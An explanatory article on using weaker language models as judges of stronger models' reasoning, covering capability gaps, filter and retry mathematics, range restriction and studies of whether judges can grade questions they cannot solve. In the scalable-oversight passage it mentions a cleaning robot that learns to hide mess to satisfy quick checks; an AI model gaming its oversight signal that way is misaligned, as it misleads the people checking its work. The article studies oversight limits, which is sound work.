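# When a Weaker Model Grades a Stronger Model's Reasoning

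## The solver, the judge and the gap between them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write out chains of reasoning when they answer hard questions. Developers often have a second model grade that reasoning, because human graders are slow and expensive and many questions have no answer key. The grades tend to be useful when the grading model knows more than the model it grades, but they become less useful as the graded model catches up and moves ahead. Researchers disagree about why. The answer affects how far people can rely on model graders for the most capable systems, which have no stronger model to grade them.

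Suppose a model answers this exam question twice: which nerve is most at risk when a patient breaks the surgical neck of the humerus, the narrow stretch of the upper arm bone just below the shoulder joint? The options are the axillary, radial, ulnar and median nerves. In the first answer, the model reasons that the axillary nerve curls around the bone at the surgical neck, that a break there can stretch or tear it, and so chooses axillary. In the second, it reasons that the radial nerve runs against the back of the humerus and touches the bone at the surgical neck, that a break there can stretch or tear it, and so chooses radial. The mistake in the second answer is the claim that the radial nerve touches the bone at the surgical neck. The nerve does run against the back of the humerus, but lower down, along the middle of the shaft.

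The model that writes these answers is the solver (also called the generator), and each written chain of steps from question to answer is a reasoning path. A solver can produce many paths for one question because it picks its words partly at random. A second model, the judge (also called the evaluator or verifier), then rates them. Suppose it uses the scale that *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applied to medical exam questions. The judge reads the question, the whole path and the final answer, but never the answer key, and returns a number from 0 to 5 with a short justification. A 4 or 5 means a right answer with sound medical reasoning, a 3 means a right answer with minor flaws, a 1 or 2 means a wrong answer or seriously flawed reasoning, and a 0 means a fundamental misunderstanding.

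A judge with accurate anatomical knowledge might give the axillary path a 5 and the radial path a 1. A judge with incorrect information about the radial nerve's location might reverse those scores. A judge without reliable anatomical knowledge might give both a 4 because both read well.

The nerve question is invented, but the same pattern appears in *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in models of different sizes. The study compares a smaller and a larger Qwen model on one exam question. Both wrote fluent, confident explanations of the same length and form, but they differed on a single anatomical fact that decided the answer. When models in the study answered wrongly, they typically carried a wrong premise confidently through to a conclusion. A judge that goes by fluency and tidy structure will miss these errors.

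### What a judge rates, and against what

Zhan and colleagues' scale doesn't separate whether the final answer is right from whether the steps are, though either can be right without the other. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey of methods, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), cites a test on olympiad-level mathematics in which the share of right answers resting on invalid reasoning reached 51.8 percent. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) reports a small and now old check in which one medical expert annotated 50 reasoning paths on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of the 16 paths that ended in the right answer, 2 contained an incorrect reasoning step. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong one, 20 contained at least one correct step. Partial credit can therefore mislead, as in the radial path above, where someone marking each step could accept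 nearly every line even though the final answer is wrong.

Some developers train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score each step. As Lee and Hockenmaier explain, its training data can come from labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, or from estimates of how often continuing from a step leads to the right answer. The estimates take little labeling effort because they need only the final answers, but they reward steps that tend to lead to the right answer, and such steps can still be invalid.

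A judge can also score one path alone or compare two. The two methods often disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Some researchers ask for both kinds of verdict. The judge in *PubMed Reasoner* (2026), a system for biomedical questions, scores two answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including soundness and support from evidence, and then names a winner or a tie. Comparison works well for small differences, but it still produces a winner when both paths are wrong.

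The most important distinction is whether the judge has a reference answer, meaning a trusted answer or explanation to grade against. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, instructs its judge to compare each response with the supplied truth and not to use its own medical judgment. This makes grading closer to matching, which a fairly weak model may be able to do. Reference answers can also cover the reasoning steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes 500 medical questions with experts' step-by-step explanations. A judge uses these explanations to grade the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and its grades correlated strongly with clinicians' grades.

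Without a reference answer, the judge has only what it learned in training. Li and colleagues note that grading without a reference suffers where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give the example of a drug dosage that must match current prescribing information, and they argue for judges that can look things up. If a fact is in neither the reasoning path nor the judge's training, the judge can't find it by reading more carefully. Reference answers can't be required everywhere, since people often ask a model a question because they don't have the answer.

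### What people do with a rating

The most direct use of a judge is to choose an answer. The solver writes several paths, and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. A competing method, self-consistency, saves the compute of running a judge by sampling several answers from one solver and taking the most common.

A rating can also filter out doubtful answers, which are then checked by a person or discarded. Developers filter machine-written training data this way, as You and colleagues note. For a judge that accepts or rejects each solution, the true positive rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. The filter's benefit, called the verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the solver's accuracy without a judge. It depends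 on both rates and on how often the solver is right. The alternative is deference, which means accepting the solver's answer without using a rating, and it is hard to improve on when the solver is strong.

In training, the rating becomes a reward, and the solver learns to write what scores well. *FaithMed* (2026) uses ratings this way to train medical reasoning. Its rubrics are yes-or-no questions about a step, such as whether the model named a conflict in the evidence it had retrieved. For each rubric, the method subtracts the average score of comparable steps from the step's score, then adds up the differences to get the step's reward. Meeting a criterion that nearly every step meets therefore adds little to the reward.

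Finally, researchers also use ratings to measure models. Sometimes the judge only checks for a match, as in *MedRouter* (2026), where GPT-5.6-luna decides whether a medical answer agrees in meaning with the known correct answer. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the judge instead reads a single correct solution and estimates how capable its writer is on a scale from 1 to 10, where 3 is the average person, 6 is level with the top 1 percent of people, and 7 or above is beyond human experts. The judge may therefore have to recognise ability greater than its own.

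The same fault in a judge affects each use differently. If a judge adds one point to every path's score, it still chooses the same path, but it lets more errors through as a filter and its measurements are too high.

### The capability gap

The capability gap is the judge's accuracy when it answers the questions alone, minus the solver's accuracy on the same questions. The gap is positive when the judge is stronger, negative when the judge is weaker, and zero when the two are equal. Zhan and colleagues tested five models separately on three sets of medical questions, so gaps can be calculated from their results. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 65.8 percent correctly, Qwen2.5-7B 57.0 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B 79.0 percent. With Llama as the judge, the gap is therefore +8.8 percentage points for Qwen's paths,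 zero for Llama's own, and −13.3 for GPT-oss-20B's.

| Solver (judge: Llama-3.1-8B) | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | +29.1 | +34.7 | +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.2 | +8.8 | +8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | −9.8 | −7.4 | +1.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B | −11.5 | −13.3 | +4.8 |

In the bottom row, the gap changes sign. Llama is the weaker model on HeadQA, which draws on Spanish health-professional exams, and on MedQA. On PubMedQA, where the task is to read a research abstract and answer yes, no or maybe, it leads by 75.4 percent to 70.6. The confidence intervals overlap, so the lead could be partly luck, but the general point that a capability gap depends on the task does not rest on this result. Calling one model simply "stronger" hides the fact that the same judge can be better than a solver at algebra and worse at pharmacology.

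The gap is also an average over questions, so a judge that is 13 points behind may still correctly answer some questions that the solver gets wrong. Those are the questions where its rating could help. The gap compares the two models only as solvers, and whether skill at solving carries over to judging is part of the dispute.

### How models came to judge models

Using models as judges spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first studied the practice systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from several chatbots, and compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 was mostly judging weaker models,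 so the gap between judge and solver was well above zero, and anyone who copied the method could keep it there by picking the strongest model available as the judge.

In the same study, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, twice each with the order swapped, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings. The failures fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when given them separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. The sample is small, but it shows that a positive gap does not guarantee a sound rating.

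Picking the strongest model as judge cannot work for a new model that is itself the strongest. In practice the trouble starts earlier, because researchers keep a judge fixed so that scores stay comparable from year to year. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) still used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, partly for consistency with earlier work. On a later version, HealthBench Professional, the grader is GPT-5.4, and the ranking in *MDIA* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 itself at 0.481, below OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians at 0.590 and the MDIA system at 0.627. The grader is marking systems that outscore it. (It does so against written criteria, which makes the job easier than judging from its own knowledge.)

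Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older solvers and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The older solvers got 17 to 26 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems right, and the newer ones got 42 to 50 percent. The judges lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points of accuracy on the newer answers. Judges trained on the newer answers instead graded them 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurately, so at least some of the loss came from unfamiliar material rather than from the gap in ability between solver and judge.

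Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that grading by a weaker judge's answers can rank a better solver below a worse one. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while solver A gets the same 80 and 5 more, and solver B gets the same 80 and 15 more. If the judge's answers are the key, solver A scores 95, because it agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong. Solver B scores 85, because it shares only 5 errors with the judge. Solver B loses a point for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The reversal is less complete with more answer options, but when Dorner and colleagues used a model with 79 percent accuracy to supply the key for ten leading models on a broad knowledge test, the ranking was still badly out of order.

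Statisticians can correct such a judge with a small sample of true labels. The main theorem shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best unbiased correction reduces the number of true labels needed by at most half. An evaluation that would have needed 1,000 expert-marked answers would still need about 500 at best.

AI safety researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the phrase for a slightly different problem, in which the supervisor has the ability to judge the work but not the time. Its example is a cleaning robot that should leave an office its user would be happy with after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, and may learn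 to hide the mess. Researchers have since extended the phrase to cover supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The remedies they study include debate, in which models argue for and against an answer before a judge.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for why ratings lose value as the solver overtakes the judge is that a judge can grade only what it could solve. It marks the radial path down if it would have answered "axillary" itself, and not otherwise. A rating then carries little more information than the judge's own answer, and once the gap turns negative the user would usually do better to defer to the solver. But in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics gradings, GPT-4 misgraded problems it could solve, so the ability to solve a problem was not sufficient for grading it there, though it may be necessary.

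A rival view holds that checking is easier than solving. A judge might fail to name the axillary nerve unprompted and still recognise as false the claim that the radial nerve touches the bone at the surgical neck. If so, a judge should stay useful even when it is somewhat weaker than the solver, and how much weaker it can be should depend on the subject. Redoing a sum exposes a slip in arithmetic, but spotting a false anatomical premise requires knowing the anatomy, because nothing in the wording marks it as false.

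On the last explanation, shared mistakes matter more than rank. Models learn from much the same text and pick up some of the same errors. A judge that is wrong about where the radial nerve runs will pass the radial path even if it does well on the rest of the exam, while a weaker model that happens to have this fact right will catch the error. Two judges with the same capability gap could then differ widely in usefulness, and evaluators would need to measure how often the judge and the solver are wrong together.

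## When acting on a rating improves the answer

A rating is worth acting on only if it gives people better answers than the solver alone would have. The improvement from a filter depends on the solver's accuracy p, the judge's true positive rate t and its false positive rate f. The judge's own accuracy at answering questions affects the improvement only through t and f, so the explanations of why ratings lose value are competing claims about what changes those two rates.

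### The gain from a filter

Of all the solutions the solver writes, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted solutions, which statisticians call precision, is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Subtracting p gives the verifier gain, a measure that Lu, Teehan and colleagues introduced in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). Putting both terms over the same denominator leaves pt − p(pt + (1 − p)f) on top, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(t − f). So:

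gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gain is zero if t equals f, because a judge that accepts right and wrong work at the same rate leaves their proportions unchanged, however strict it is. The gain is also zero if p is 1, because the solver makes no errors. If t is smaller than f, the gain is negative, and the user would do better to reverse the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a solver gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and a judge accepts 90 percent of the correct solutions, or 540. If the judge also accepts 32 percent of the 400 wrong solutions, or 128, then 80.8 percent of the 668 accepted solutions are correct, about 21 points above the solver's original accuracy. If it instead accepts 83 percent of the wrong solutions, or 332, then 61.9 percent of the accepted solutions are correct, and the gain is about 2 points. A developer who checked only how often the judge accepts correct solutions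 would see no difference between the two cases.

The odds that an accepted solution is right are the solver's own odds multiplied by t/f, which is a quicker way to do this calculation. In the first case t/f is 2.8, which turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 4.2 to 1. In the second it is 1.08, so the odds hardly change. The next table, also an illustration, keeps t at 0.9 and varies the solver.

| Solver's accuracy | Gain in points if f = 0.32 | Gain in points if f = 0.83 |
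|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.2 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 20.8 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The judge in the middle column stays the same, but its gain falls from 25 points to 3 as the solver improves. When the solver is 95 percent accurate, the judge still cuts the share of wrong answers from 5 percent to 1.8 percent. A shrinking gain is therefore poor evidence that a judge is getting worse. Testing for a decline requires measuring t and f for solvers of different strengths.

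The difference t − f has a long history in medical testing, where it is known as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for picking a judge that will compare models. If a model's true pass rate is x, the judge reports tx + f(1 − x), so a true difference between two models shrinks by the factor t − f. With the rates above, a real lead of 10 points would show up as 5.8 points when f is 0.32 and as 0.7 when f is 0.83. (This assumes that the judge has the same rates for both models, which is doubtful when one is much stronger.)

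The best judge for comparing models may be the worse filter, because precision depends on t/f, not t − f. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3 percent were violations. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the harmless responses. The second caught 57 percent and wrongly flagged 8 percent. Collot and colleagues prefer the first, which has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). But the second has the higher t/f (about 7 against 5), and 41 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 32 percent for the first. The second is therefore the better choice for someone who needs reliable flags and can accept more missed violations.

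The same ratio determines when asking more judges helps. A majority vote raises precision only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared one call to a random judge with the majority of nine calls, using a pool of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The factor was slightly larger for wrong answers, and final accuracy barely moved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many solutions the solver wrote.

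### Rejecting an answer and trying again

The user can have the solver try again until the judge accepts an answer, instead of setting rejected answers aside. If every question were equally hard, accuracy would approach the judge's precision with more retries. Lu and colleagues tested their measure against actual retries, with up to ten attempts, and found that it predicted the improvement better at ten attempts than at three.

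With few attempts a filter can do harm. Iyengar counts a question as failed if the judge accepts nothing, and derives the chance of success after N attempts:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the judge accepts any one attempt. With a single attempt the formula reduces to pt, which cannot exceed p. In the illustration with f at 0.32, success is 54 percent after one attempt, below the 60 percent the solver achieves unaided. It rises to 72 percent after two attempts and 78 percent after three, approaching the ceiling of 81 percent.

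Iyengar found the same loss in a software agent that fixes reported bugs in real programs. With one attempt per bug, filtering the agent's fixes through a judge lowered its success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's method for planning such systems used no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

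The ceiling can also be misleading because p, t and f are usually averages over many questions, while retrying happens one question at a time. As an extreme example, suppose the solver is always right on 60 percent of questions and always wrong on the other 40 percent. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.32, 80.8 percent of the accepted first solutions are correct, because the judge rejects most of the wrong ones. But retrying leaves overall accuracy at 60 percent, because every new solution to the impossible questions is also wrong, and the judge eventually accepts one.

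In a milder case, the solver might be right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and 25 percent of the time on the rest, which still averages 60 percent. Retrying raises accuracy to 98 percent on the easy half and 48 percent on the hard half, or 73 percent overall, a gain of 13 points instead of 21. Whenever t is above f and both are the same for every question, the pooled figure overstates the gain from retrying, unless all the questions are equally hard. The pooled figure is correct for a filter that only discards what it rejects.

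Real questions vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B solved a set of 128 competition mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct solution for 96 percent of them. The measured rates give 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. The judges' error rates also varied with difficulty. When Iyengar used pooled rates to predict the benefit of nine judge calls on GPQA, the predictions were two to three times the real benefit. With 64 attempts, for example, the predicted benefit was 10.0 points and the real benefit was 4.8.

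When a system keeps retrying, hard questions cause most of the errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, judged them with a limited set of automatic tests, and used a fuller set to determine which were correct. The easy tasks passed within a few attempts. On the remaining tasks, a faulty program was more likely to pass the limited tests, so the false positive rate rose with the number of attempts.

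Stroebl and colleagues also considered penalties for mistakes. When the penalty for accepting a faulty program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. With higher penalties, making no attempts could be best. The filter in the first illustration would barely break even with a penalty of four. Out of 100 accepted answers, about 81 are right, and the 19 wrong ones cancel out the value of 76 right ones.

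### Overriding a stronger solver

So far t and f have been given. A judge might arrive at them by solving the question itself and accepting the solver's answer if the two answers match. Real judges do something like this at least part of the time. On hard problems, *Variation in Verification* (2025) traced 39.1 percent of wrongful rejections to mistakes in the judge's own reference answer.

Suppose the questions have four options, the solver is right 80 percent of the time and the judge 60 percent, a capability gap of −20 points. Suppose also that they make their errors independently and that each picks among the wrong options at random. This is an illustration, and the assumption of independence is generous, since models that share mistakes will agree on wrong answers more often. Out of 1,500 questions:

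- both are right on 720
- only the solver is right on 480
- only the judge is right on 180
- both choose the same wrong option on 40
- they choose different wrong options on 80

The solver and the judge agree on 760 questions, about 51 percent, and their shared answer is right on 720 of those, about 95 percent. On the 740 questions where they disagree, the solver is right about 65 percent of the time, the judge is right about 24 percent of the time, and neither is right in the remaining 11 percent.

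This weaker judge is very useful as a filter. It picks out half the questions, and the solver is right on 95 percent of those, compared with 80 percent overall. But if the user has to answer every question and replaces the solver's answer with the judge's wherever they differ, the user gains 180 right answers and loses 480, ending with 900 out of 1,500, or 60 percent. That matches the judge's own accuracy because the user is now giving the judge's answer every time.

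Deferring to the solver would have produced 1,200 right answers, or 80 percent, without running a judge, so it is the baseline to beat. The judge was right on 180 questions where the solver was wrong, but this helps only if the user can tell those questions apart from the 480 where the judge wrongly disagreed with the solver. Knowing that the two disagree isn't enough to do that.

The next table repeats the calculation for judges of different accuracy, with the solver still at 80 percent.

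| Judge's accuracy | Capability gap | Share of questions where they agree | Right when they agree | Solver right when they disagree | Judge right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −55 | 25% | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| 40% | −40 | 36% | 89% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | −20 | 51% | 95% | 65% | 24% |
| 80% | 0 | 65% | 98% | 46% | 46% |
| 90% | +10 | 73% | 99% | 29% | 66% |

Overriding improves accuracy only in the bottom row, where the judge is more accurate than the solver. Only then is the judge right and the solver wrong more often than the reverse. Filtering has a much lower threshold, because it helps whenever t exceeds f. In this model t is the judge's accuracy and f is a third of its error rate, so filtering helps as soon as the judge does better than the 25 percent it would get by guessing. Even a judge 40 points less accurate than the solver raises the accuracy of accepted answers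 from 80 to 89 percent, though it accepts only about a third of the solver's answers.

Parity therefore matters much more to someone who wants the judge to correct the solver than to someone who wants to know which answers to trust. A hospital could give a clinician only the answers on which the two models disagree. If the judge is 60 percent accurate, the clinician would read 740 of the 1,500 answers and see 260 of the solver's 300 errors. A random sample of 740 answers would contain about 148 errors.

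The result about overriding agrees with a 1982 theorem on voting by Nitzan and Paroush. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, the best way to combine independent voters of known accuracy on a yes-or-no question is to weight each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. With only two voters, the better one always has the larger weight, so its vote decides the outcome. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that the best possible rule in this case is exactly as accurate as the better voter alone.

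More voters can change that. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), the best weighting of several models beats each of them alone, "excluding extreme cases". A pair of unequal voters has to be one of the exceptions. In the four-option illustration, adding a second independent judge with 60 percent accuracy is enough to improve the result. When both judges choose the same alternative to the solver's answer, that alternative is more likely to be right, and switching to it raises accuracy from 80 percent to about 83. This is a small gain for running two more models, and it relies on all three models being independent.

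All of this applies to a judge that only compares answers. A judge that can find a false step in the solver's reasoning, even on questions it would have got wrong itself, could justify overriding the solver's answer below parity.

### When all the paths are good

To choose the best of several paths, a judge has to rate them in the right order, which is harder when the paths are close in quality. Suppose a judge rates paths out of 100, and each rating is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The judge will order two paths correctly 98 percent of the time if one is truly 30 points better, 76 percent if it is 10 points better, and 56 percent if it is 2 points better. A weak solver writes some good paths and some terrible ones, while a strong solver's paths may all be decent, so an equally precise judge has to make more close comparisons for the strong solver.

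The effect on correlations is called range restriction, and people who run medical exams have dealt with it for decades. Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates who sat the same exam more than once. Marks on the first two sittings had a correlation of 0.897. Among the 1,565 candidates who passed the first sitting, the correlation between the second and third sittings was 0.704, because their abilities were less spread out. The typical error in a mark hardly changed, at 3.07 percentage points for everyone and 3.18 for those who had passed.

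The loss also reduces the benefit of picking the top-rated path. If the rating error stays at 10 points and the true quality of a solver's paths is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the ratings have a correlation of 0.89 with true quality. Taking the top-rated of four paths then improves on a random pick by about 18 points. If the standard deviation falls to 5, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the improvement to about 2.3 points, where a perfect judge would have gained about 5. The benefit falls to an eighth when the spread falls to a quarter, because there is less to gain and the judge finds a smaller part of it.

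In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found the same pattern in a real judge. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. When the answers to each prompt included a deliberately bad one, the scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the reference labels. Without the bad answers, the correlation was 0.47. Part of that remaining correlation came from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts that tended to get good answers, which doesn't help choose between answers to one prompt. Within single prompts the correlation was 0.27, and picking the top-scored of four answers achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

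Close calls were not the only trouble. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. Landesberg then had it compare pairs of answers directly, and on the same pairs the share of the possible improvement that it captured rose from 21 to 61 percent. It was right 66.3 percent of the time where the answers were close in quality and 94.1 percent where they were far apart, so the difficulty of close calls remained after most of the ties had gone. (Direct comparison isn't always the better choice. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt that took account of the computing used, it did worse than scoring.)

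Range restriction may explain a finding that a judge's ratings correlate less well with the truth for stronger solvers. It could lower the correlation even for a judge far ahead of the solver, so the drop doesn't show that the gap is to blame. Tighe and colleagues recommend reporting the typical size of the error, which doesn't depend on the spread. Researchers can also correct the correlation if they know how wide the spread was before it narrowed. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated applicants to a medical school whose entrance test correlated 0.57 with later success. Among the fifth who were admitted, the correlation was 0.40, even after an allowance for the use of school grades in the selection. Averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, three of the four corrections they tried came within 0.01 of the true figure. If a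 judge's correlation still falls after such a correction, or its typical error grows as the solver improves, the judge is grading the stronger solver's work less well.

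## The view that a judge can grade only what it could solve

If a judge grades a stronger solver's work less well, the reason may be that the solver can answer questions the judge can't. On this view, grading an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a judge that doesn't know where the radial nerve runs can't grade reasoning that depends on the nerve's course.

Developers often tell a judge to solve the question first and then compare its answer with the solver's, which supports the argument. If the judge's own answer is wrong, it will reject a correct answer, as some judges did in *Variation in Verification*, and accept any answer that repeats its mistake.

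### Questions the judge got wrong

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had models answer questions and then grade answers to the same questions. Six models each answered 200 questions once: 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) and 160 new questions on business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked every answer against a human-written solution. Five of the models then served as judges. In one task they marked single answers right or wrong. In the other they chose between a right and a wrong answer, seeing each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if a judge changed its choice.

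The next table shows how closely the judges agreed with the analysts on the pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It separates the questions each judge had answered correctly ("solved") from those it had answered wrongly ("failed"). The judges graded with no reference answer, with their own earlier answer as the reference, or with a human-written one.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer | Failed, human reference |
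|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions the judges had failed than on those they had solved. The exception, Qwen, did badly on both groups, so solving a question did not guarantee grading it well. Using the judge's own answer as the reference widened the gap between the two groups for every judge, as the view implies.

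The pairs are better evidence than the single answers. Llama's agreement on single answers fell from 0.62 on solved questions to 0.21 on failed ones, but part of such a fall can occur because kappa depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones on every question. Its kappa is 0.71 where 60 percent of the answers are correct and 0.49 where only 15 percent are. Other models also tend to fail the questions the judge fails, so fewer of the answers to those questions are correct, and kappa can drop even if the judge grades them just as well. Each pair has exactly one correct answer, so this share is the same for solved and failed questions.

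Agreement on the failed pairs didn't fall to zero, though. GPT-4o, Llama and Phi-4 stayed at 0.22 to 0.28, with margins of error between 0.10 and 0.15. This could mean that judges can grade some questions they can't solve. It could also mean that judges failed some questions they usually get right, because each model answered only once and a single error anywhere made the whole answer wrong.

### What a trusted answer adds

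With a human reference, GPT-4o and Llama did almost as well on the pairs they had failed as on those they had solved. Weaker judges also improved a lot but finished lower. Across all pairs, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85 and Qwen's from 0.17 to 0.56. Qwen with human references did better than GPT-4o with its own answers when grading single answers (0.63 against 0.52), but worse on pairs (0.56 against 0.64). A good reference can therefore make up for a weaker judge in some tasks.

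It matters most that the reference is correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues found agreement of 0.69 when the judge had human references and 0.61 when it had GPT-4o's own verified answers, a difference small enough to be chance. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Unchecked references are risky, since 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent. One lost a minus sign and gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

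Grading against a reference still takes some ability. Programs that picked the answer most similar to the human reference reached a kappa of at most 0.38, lower than any of the five judges. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs. On its reasoning pairs, a reference written by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 77.1 to 85.7 percent and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 65.8 to 74.4 percent. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 51.5 percent without the reference and 50.1 percent with it, about the 50 percent expected from guessing.

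The smallest judge also scored below 50 percent on difficult chat and safety pairs, even when it reasoned before its verdict. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that judging requires a minimum level of capability. That minimum varies with the task and the prompt. The same judge reached 70.3 percent on the reasoning pairs when it reasoned first, and 58 percent on the safety pairs when the prompt included seven worked examples.

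When a task has no single right answer, written criteria can help in a similar way. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between a judge's grades and experts' grades from 0.204 to 0.627.

The judges' recovery when given a reference doesn't show that difficulty solving a question caused their difficulty checking answers to it. A question might be hard to solve and, for separate reasons, hard to check. A reference removes both difficulties by turning the task into a comparison.

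### Ignorance or difficulty

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) splits questions in the same way for eleven judges, which graded answers from three generally weaker solvers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the judges had F1 scores of 86 to 91 on questions they had answered correctly and 33 to 55 on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

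This gap is much less informative than it looks, because F1 depends heavily on how often the solver is right. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the question. This judge grades equally well on the questions it solved and those it failed. But if the solver is right on 70 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second, the judge's F1 is 85 on the first and 38 on the second, which is close to the real figures.

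Lin and colleagues saw the problem and divided the items again by whether the solver's answer was right. The judges did well mainly when the solver was right, even on questions they had failed themselves, because they tended to accept answers. On MMLU-Pro they accepted 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than they should have. When the judge had solved the question and the solver hadn't, the judges scored only 0.46 to 0.75 out of 1, although they were instructed to work out their own solution first. Newer models miss errors too. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the flawed steps in a set of hard reasoning paths.

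Lin and colleagues then measured how strongly a judge's ability to solve a question correlated with its ability to grade an answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. They conclude that the two abilities are largely independent.

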